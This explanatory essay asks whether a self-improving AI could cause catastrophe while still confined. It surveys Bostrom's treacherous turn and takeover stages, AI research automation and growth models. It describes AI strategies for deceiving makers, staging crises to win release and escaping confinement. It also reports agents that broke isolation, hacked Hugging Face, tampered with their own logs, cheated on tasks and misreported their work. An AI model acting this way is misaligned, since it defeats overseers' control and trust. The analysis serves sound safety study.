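# How AI that improves itself could cause a global catastrophe before it escapes confinement

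## The claim and the stages of AI development it refers to

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a process could leave human intelligence far behind. This section concerns the claim that a self-improving AI could cause a global catastrophe while it is still inside the laboratory that made it. The claim is less familiar than the main fear about self-improvement, which is that an AI will escape its makers, spread through the internet and become too strong to stop.

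In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) sorted several dozen possible AI disasters by how powerful the AI is when they occur. They considered the period when the AI is still in the laboratory fairly safe, but they named some exceptions, and the claim comes from these.

### Terms

Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a global catastrophe. They exclude unemployment, accidents with self-driving cars, and even futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its prospects. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set a far lower threshold, using the term loosely for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They would not count an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, but they would count an influenza pandemic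 that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes unharmed. They don't set an exact threshold between the two. By this definition global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars. Extinction belongs to a smaller and more serious class within theirs, existential risks, which also includes any permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

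The two thresholds are far apart. If a confined AI gave advice that led to a pandemic with 10 million dead, Bostrom and Cirkovic would call the result a global catastrophe, but about 799 of every 800 people would still be alive and civilisation would survive. The claim about confined AI uses the stricter threshold, so showing that such a system could do terrible harm is not enough to show that the claim is true.

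Recursive self-improvement also has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, which the AI developer Anthropic uses, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company has not reached that point. Scribner (2026) reached the same conclusion in *What "RSI" means*, written for the news site Axios in September. In the loose sense, where AI does part of the work, the process is well under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The loose sense is more useful for judging danger, because an AI with a hidden flaw could damage the training of a successor (any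 later system it helps to design, train or test) while doing only a quarter of the work.

Takeoff is the period in which self-improving AI goes from about human level to far above it. Writers usually distinguish between hard and soft takeoffs. In a hard takeoff, one AI gains control of the world within weeks or months, while in a soft takeoff, many AIs develop side by side over years. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that these terms conflate how long takeoff lasts with how many projects are involved, since several projects could take off quickly at the same time. They therefore define a hard takeoff by its speed alone. An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

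Confinement means the technical and human barriers that limit what a system can reach and affect, such as a computer with no network connection or a rule that an engineer must approve every change to the code. Escape means that a system runs or acts outside its operators' control, against their intent. Because escape must be against the operators' intent, a model that a company tests, judges safe and puts on sale has not escaped, even if the company has badly misjudged it.

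### From narrow AI to singleton

Turchin and Denkenberger took their outline of AI's future from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They added a middle period, which they named young AI, when systems already improve themselves and surpass most humans but are not yet superintelligent. Four of the six stages below, from seed AI to hidden AI, belong to this period.

| Stage | What sets it apart from the stage before | Before or after escape |
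|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | The starting point: skill in particular tasks, no self-improvement | Before |
| Seed AI | The system begins to improve itself, probably with human help | Before |
| Treacherous turn | The system stops cooperating with its makers | Before |
| Jailed AI | The system has turned, but its makers still control it | Before |
| Hidden AI | The system has reached the internet, but cannot yet take over the world | After |
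| Singleton | The system has taken over the Earth | After |

Narrow AI includes programs that play games or drive cars, along with the military drones and home robots that Turchin and Denkenberger thought might arrive by 2024. Such a system can outperform every human at one task, such as finding flaws in software, and can do great damage by performing it. It belongs to the stage before escape only in a trivial sense, since its owners usually deploy it on purpose.

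The feedback loop begins with seed AI. Turchin and Denkenberger placed this stage near human-level intelligence and took their dates from a 2017 survey, in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061 and about one in ten thought it possible by 2023. They expected the later stages of young AI to follow over anything from weeks to years, but thought some might never occur. The leading models of 2026 don't fit neatly into any of these stages. The closest match is seed AI with human assistance, because the models are far too general to count as narrow AI and do a growing share of AI research, but Anthropic still finds large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

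Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a moment more than a stage. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to pursue its own aims against all resistance. The early good behaviour may be a plan to gain strength, or it may be sincere in a sense. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money, and no test could detect deception during this period because the AI isn't deceiving anyone. Then the AI becomes smart enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

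An AI that has turned against its makers has good reason to hide this until it is strong enough to win. Its makers may therefore be unable to tell a seed AI from a jailed one, although the two are defined as separate stages.

Bostrom's story also runs in a different order from the 2018 list. The researchers test their seed AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment for trials. The signs are all good, so they trust the AI and let it out. It attacks only afterwards, so the story has no jailed stage. In Turchin and Denkenberger's list, the AI turns against its makers before it escapes, so for a time they are confining an opponent, whether or not they know it.

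Turchin and Denkenberger expect a confined AI to be in a hurry, since its owners might switch it off and a rival system might overtake it. They argue that this pressure would make very different systems act alike. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wished humanity well would both first need to survive and gather resources. The benevolent one might choose gentler means, but only where they did not put its success at risk.

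Escape separates the jailed AI stage from the hidden AI stage. A hidden AI would keep improving itself somewhere on the internet and acquire money, machines and other resources while its former owners and perhaps other AIs pursued it. If it wins, it becomes a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton broadly as any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent every threat to its own supremacy, so a democratic world republic would qualify. Turchin and Denkenberger use the word for an AI that has taken over the Earth, and tentatively expected one in about 2100.

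### Why confinement looked safe

Turchin and Denkenberger write that "there is not much risk from AI before it leaves its initial confinement", but they list exceptions. A confined AI could give bad advice through a narrow channel such as a text interface. An oracle AI, which may only answer questions, could do this with advice that looks helpful but causes harm much later. A confined AI could also stage a nuclear war so that its operators release it in the hope that it will fight on their side. It could create a global danger and demand full power as the only one able to avert it, or predict a danger that does not exist.

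These exceptions are serious, because a nuclear war started from inside the laboratory would be as bad as most of what Turchin and Denkenberger fear from an escaped AI. "Not much risk" must therefore mean that they thought such events unlikely. Elsewhere in the same paper, they estimate that AI failures will be most probable and most serious between the first self-improving AI and AI reaching global power, a period that begins in confinement. The two statements are consistent only if nearly all of that peak in risk comes after escape. They may well have thought so, but they attach no numbers to either statement and leave the relative likelihood of the scenarios to future work.

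They also don't argue for the judgement at any length, though the reasoning is easy to supply. A program can hurt people only through an outlet, such as a network, a robot, or a person who does what it suggests. Confinement closes these outlets, so the program can't hurt anyone while confinement holds. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it is why laboratories use containment. But it depends on three assumptions, each of which could be false even while confinement holds.

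One assumption behind confinement is that nothing harmful leaves by the permitted routes. But the AI's owners want code, designs, forecasts or advice from it, and they will take these out of the laboratory and use them. Restricting how much the AI can output does little to limit the effects of acting on that output, especially if people cannot check it.

The reasoning also assumes that people will not release a flawed system themselves. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers release one after careful testing. They might also release a successor, in which case the original stays confined. Bostrom describes an AI that accepts its own shutdown and malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure place more trust in the next system, which has similar aims. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage because it doesn't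 have to devote resources to hiding or fighting. They think such a system could cooperate until very late and turn on its owners only once it is a full superintelligence with a large infrastructure. This route leads to a singleton without a hidden AI stage.

The remaining assumption is that people will not fight over the system. An AI valuable enough to fight over could lead to a catastrophe without misbehaving or doing anything at all. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who see this coming might threaten or take pre-emptive action. The struggle could also start within a country. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that accumulates power unnoticed through its private use of AI, until democratic institutions can no longer restrain it.

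Nearly all of Turchin and Denkenberger's exceptions concern what a confined AI might output, and in most of them the AI is trying to escape. When operators release it, they do so under threat or in a panic. The paper's discussion of confinement barely covers operators who are satisfied with a bad system and release it, or governments that go to war over a good one. Its remarks elsewhere on arms races and on company owners who put profit before safety are relevant to these cases, but it does not apply them to the period before escape.

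### One sealed machine, or thousands of working copies

AI companies put their best models to work, rather than keeping them on a single machine in a locked room, reachable only through a text screen, as the word "jailed" suggests. A developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without any public release, is usually called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, in which engineers are still building the model and it does no useful work yet. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and to use some of them only internally.

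Customers use a model through an interface that meters and logs their use, and the developer has usually trained that model to refuse dangerous requests. Controls can be much looser inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers keep for research and which comply with any request. Internal systems may read the company's private code, edit experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite a system's standing instructions, so they could cause it to do harm through malice or carelessness.

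Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude worked through the live jobs, found the one obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

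Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that Claude is now part of one of the human barriers meant to contain it.

The number of copies may be the largest departure from the old picture. Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers a single developer's computers could match once AI reaches expert level in AI research. They estimate that OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes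 that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's. Even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

The argument from "no outlet" is weak in such a place, because the systems constantly use outlets that the company opened for good reasons. Kwon and Casper argue that when an AI can call other AIs, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter later behaviour, no single check captures the combined risk, whether it filters inputs, reviews outputs or periodically audits the whole system. Even the system's boundary becomes hard to define. There may also be no clear moment of release, because engineers can keep retraining and reconnecting an internal model without ever issuing a new version. The change does help operators in one respect, because many working agents give them far more behaviour to examine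 than a confined AI that can only communicate through a text screen.

The old stages fit a 2026 incident poorly. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity evaluations, each isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. This was an escape because the agents acted outside their operators' control and against their operators' intent. But they had not set up the lasting, hard-to-contain network that Chan and colleagues fear from more capable systems, and they were hardly hiding in the way Turchin and Denkenberger imagined, since they were still working on the task OpenAI had given them.

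## AI before full self-improvement: existing dangers and automated research

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm with ordinary hacking skill, without improving themselves. Much of the danger from a self-improving AI likewise comes from what it can already do, and that danger would remain even if a laboratory barred its models from AI research.

### Error, malice and accepted risk

Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI disasters by who causes them as well as by how powerful the AI is. The philosopher Émile Torres had divided man-made catastrophes into errors and "terrors", meaning acts by people who want to kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger added people who knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for their own gain, and groups whose members each act sensibly but together produce a result none of them wants. The division helps with prevention because it shows whose behaviour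 a safeguard has to change.

Turchin and Denkenberger's example of human error is the safety driver of an Uber test car who wasn't watching the road when the car crashed. A lapse like that becomes a global danger only where the system has global reach, as nuclear warning systems do. An alert in such a system starts a series of steps planned in advance, and leaders have minutes to decide. Turchin and Denkenberger write that computer mistakes were a main cause of past nuclear near misses, and that only quick human intervention prevented war, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov intervened in 1983. Handing more of those steps to an AI would leave fewer people able to intervene as Petrov did.

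Malicious actors include hostile states, criminal hackers and doomsday cults. Narrow AI could make them much more dangerous, for instance by writing deceptive emails. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that malicious software aimed at a single kind of system would kill everyone. They think a global catastrophe is possible if many such programs appeared at once, or if one could reach nearly every computer and its makers had designed it for maximum damage. If the threat grew gradually, security companies could prepare and people could switch off the most exposed systems, but a sudden breakthrough would leave no time for either.

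Their example of someone who knowingly takes a risk is a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment because success would bring fame. In AI, they are thinking of company owners who put profit before safety. They describe such people as "rational", in quotation marks. Each person considers their own gamble and ignores how many others are taking the same one. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%.

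OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 comes close to this description. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, over one holiday weekend, the company explained how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration. Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. In its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

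AI companies may race for reasons other than greed. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which company is in front. Each company can therefore believe the race is dangerous and still have a reason to take part. Turchin and Denkenberger think society-wide measures could break this kind of deadlock, but regulating a single participant could not.

### Taking power without self-improvement

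Turchin and Denkenberger report that two AI researchers, Kaj Sotala and Paul Christiano, suggested in 2016 that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, with little or no recursive self-improvement. In the standard account of an AI takeover, by contrast, self-improvement puts one system many orders of magnitude ahead of everyone else.

To cause a catastrophe, an AI or its owner has to be stronger than the people and institutions that stand in the way. Great skill at designing weapons or at strategy might be enough, and an AI could have either skill without being able to design a better AI. Turchin and Denkenberger describe two ways this might happen. The AI could speed up the development of another military technology, or it could serve the secret service of a nuclear power, which already has armed forces, information and almost unlimited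 money. In both cases the AI gives an already strong organisation an extra advantage. Christiano described "prosaic AI", a system built from existing techniques, mainly neural networks. Such a system might be dangerous as a weapon even if it had little ability to improve itself. Today's leading models are prosaic AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger support the strategic route in part by noting that AI already beats people at several board games. This is weak evidence, because a board game has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times, while a government gets one attempt at a crisis and can't see most of its opponent's moves. They also accept that the advantage would be much smaller than a superintelligence's, so using it might require a physical war or the creation of dangerous weapons. Rivals would have a better chance of noticing and resisting, which makes a takeover less likely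 to succeed, but the resulting war could itself be the catastrophe. A successful takeover would meet the strict threshold only if it ended civilisation, which a dictator would have reason to avoid because he needs people to rule.

Turchin and Denkenberger also list the absence of advanced AI as a risk, since humanity might need its help to control dangerous biotechnology. Holding AI back for decades would leave people to control it without that help.

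### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because the company considered it too good at finding software vulnerabilities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic reports that within weeks Mythos had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important systems, and that the difficulty for defenders had shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough.

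Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, meaning to turn a known weakness into a working break-in, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This makes the Glasswing count of ten thousand flaws somewhat weaker evidence of progress, because it measures discovery. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of those flaws an earlier model would have found with the same spending.

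A seven-month lead is also temporary. On June 9 Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. By December two newer OpenAI models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network.

Stokel-Walker describes sceptics who see Anthropic's alarming announcements as business strategy, and notes that the company called for the option of a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Anthropic's motives may well have been mixed, but Epoch AI's finding about exploitation doesn't depend on them.

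The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos in March, when the company polled them about it. So a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for the public was helping to build later models, and no rule against release would have affected that use.

### The steps of AI research

To build a better model, researchers choose an idea to try, turn it into an experiment, write the code, run it and study the result. If the result looks good, they include the change in a large training run and test the finished model. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up all the others. Which steps AI does well therefore matters more than what share of the work it does.

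To track this, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks in six phases. (O\*NET is the database that American economists use to divide jobs into tasks.) The paper rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The table uses these phases.

| Phase | What it includes | What AI did by summer 2026 |
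|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Little: high-level planning was a minimal part of agents' output at OpenAI |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Some: agents designed all the experiments in one Anthropic project |
| Build | Code and datasets | Most of the code at Anthropic |
| Run | Training runs, test runs, hardware | A growing amount of monitoring at OpenAI |
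| Analyse | Results, models, outside research | Reproducing published results: near the top score on a standard test, according to Anthropic |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | More than in January at OpenAI |

Coding is the part of AI research that AI has automated most. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand,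 and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

Models also do well at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. They do show that models improved a lot at the same task within a year.

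In a harder trial, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, with computing costs of about $18,000. They devised and ran every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

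Choosing well when no score is available is the part of research that still depends most on people. Anthropic tested this ability using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point, asked for a next step, and had another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compare the model's suggestion with the researcher's. Mythos Preview gave the better suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

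### From assistance to leading the work

The broadest single figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that AI completed 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the result on Epoch AI's scale.

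The 26% is the share of work at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning AI did at least large parts of it under close direction. None was at level 5. IT之家 gives the starting point as under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues report 1% for March, but the rise is steep either way.

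However, Claude rated its own share of the work, and it also judged the next-step test and the results behind Anthropic's figures for Claude's task success rate. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A judge that shares the worker's blind spots could consistently be too generous. But to produce the whole trend, it would have to become much more generous within six months, which seems unlikely, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the figures themselves.

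OpenAI describes a similar change using different measures. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every day people worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

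Fewer OpenAI researchers now attend the sessions where they used to get help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher is also at its highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company has far more computing power than it had then, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos let them produce about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a real fourfold gain would not make AI improve four times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own estimate implied that doubling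 it would take a speedup nearer fortyfold. The evaluation group METR has since judged that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the news agency AP (2026).

### METR's time horizon

METR also created the best-known measure of how much work an AI can do alone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes or a day.

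By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours. METR could only give a lower limit of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, because it was running out of long enough tasks.

The horizon used to double about every seven months, or roughly triple each year. It has grown faster since 2024, but sources differ on how much. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months and Anthropic at about four. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, with the horizon growing 40% faster from October 2024, which would mean a doubling about every five months. It also found that its own index, which combines many tests, had been rising almost twice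 as fast since April 2024 as before.

Chan and colleagues extend the three-month trend and conclude that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. That forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,450 hours by June 2028, or nearly nine months of work at 167 hours a month. If it doubles every three months, it passes three years. If growth had returned to the older seven-month doubling time in April 2026, the horizon would reach only about 210 hours, or a little over five weeks. "Several months" is therefore a cautious forecast if the recent trend continues, but more than the older pace would produce.

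*METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast years to companies starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. That spending could multiply quickly while it was a small part of the total, but it cannot do so for long once it is a large part. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen any of the trends it measured bend.

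The 50% success standard also causes problems. Anthropic states that the trend looks the same if a model must succeed 80% of the time. Readers who replied to the forum post disagreed, because they read the 80% results as showing that growth had surged and then returned to roughly its earlier rate. One of them added that some METR staff also suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% figures. A 50% success rate is useful in programming, where running the code often shows whether it works, but it is much less useful for a three-month research project if checking the result takes another month.

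Epoch AI's main complaint is that the tasks leave out work that a researcher at a leading company may have to do, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. Adjusting a small, old language model, by contrast, is a self-contained job with a clear result.

### Where the models still fail

OpenAI's experience confirms a wide gap between test tasks and real ones. Over six months in 2026, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. Some researchers may have stepped in to save time rather than because the agent was stuck. Still, these tasks were well within the horizons that METR had measured, without human help, for the best models of the period.

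Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. They also describe systems that disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. Cheating is especially harmful in research because an agent that raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test produces a false result that looks like progress. If the agent also misrepresents its work, a supervisor who reads only the summary won't discover the cheating.

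AI-written code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to accept. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and the software it concerns, and counts the fix as successful if the project's tests pass. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in about two years. However, Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and others, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which found that many proposed code changes (PRs) that pass the tests would not be accepted into the project. The tests check whether a fix works, but the people who maintain the software must also be able to understand it and build on it. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, so this weakness may be temporary.

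The newest models still fall short of human employees at some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of them on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Why there is no sharp line

Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement requires an AI to develop its successor without human help. Crossing that threshold may change very little. If people do 2% of the work one month and none the next, the pace of research may hardly differ, while the earlier fall from 50% to 2% could have transformed it. Epoch AI similarly argues that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be speeding up research substantially. The feedback loop is not new either. Chan and colleagues point out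 that better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. AI differs in how much of the next generation the current one produces.

Companies have tried to set thresholds short of the strict definition, but have had trouble telling whether a model has crossed them. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing tests cannot measure or forecast the automation of AI research well enough, and that it may be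 hard to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance.

Human supervision is just as hard to use as a dividing line, because it can formally remain in place while people review less of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An employee can therefore approve work without knowing much about it. This still formally counts as assisted research, but a flaw the employee misses will reach the successor just as it would without supervision.

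Laboratories are now looking for a limit they can measure directly. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed one based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models to a set standard. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares Anthropic's figures and welcomes the idea, but warns that using loss has drawbacks. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model to do far more of its research.

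## How the feedback loop sets the speed of takeoff

A laboratory could use AI to do all its research and still improve its models no faster each year than the year before. Automating the research creates the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement, but the research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Progress accelerates only if the AI's gains outweigh the added difficulty. How quickly it accelerates also depends on how long each cycle takes.

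### Good's argument and Solomonoff's equations

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

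Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some other input holds up the loop. Suppose a machine takes one year to design a successor that is 10% better, and the successor takes two years to achieve the next 10%. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good argued, but progress slows.

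The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff quantified this feedback loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the price of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years. A fixed yearly budget would then buy more and more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

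At starting prices, a year's budget in one of Solomonoff's cases buys machines with a tenth of the capacity of the human computer science community. In the equations, the combined community of people and machines then becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Ten times the budget only shortens this to about four and a half years, because the feedback loop produces most of the growth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working before that point, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years.

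In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a simpler version of this model. In his version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The artificial researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, however many terms one adds, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

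This result depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. In practice, it has taken more and more researchers to keep chips improving at a steady pace, so a useful model has to include this rising difficulty.

### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of technological progress in which ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues apply its central equation to AI:

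dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality, meaning how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing hardware yields.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time.
- E is research labour, counted as the number of effective researchers, human or AI.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra progress comes from having more researchers at work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

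Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of A, which is E^λ divided by A^β. Doubling the research labour multiplies this rate by 2^λ, while doubling A divides it by 2^β. If a fixed number of people did all the research, every improvement would therefore slow later growth. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a steadily growing number of researchers.

Under full automation, AI does the research. Chan and colleagues set E equal to kA, where k is a constant, so research labour grows in proportion to software quality. This is simplest to see when A measures how efficiently a model runs, since doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a model, a higher A yields a more capable model, not more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in capability is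 worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they acknowledge is questionable.

With E tied to A, doubling A multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. The equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

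Cunningham and colleagues reach the same three outcomes without assuming full automation. They estimate how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability, and how much a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. They multiply the two to get the strength of the loop, then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search, which includes the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% in total. A laboratory could cross this threshold while still employing people, and full automation wouldn't guarantee crossing it.

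### Ten times faster in 17 months

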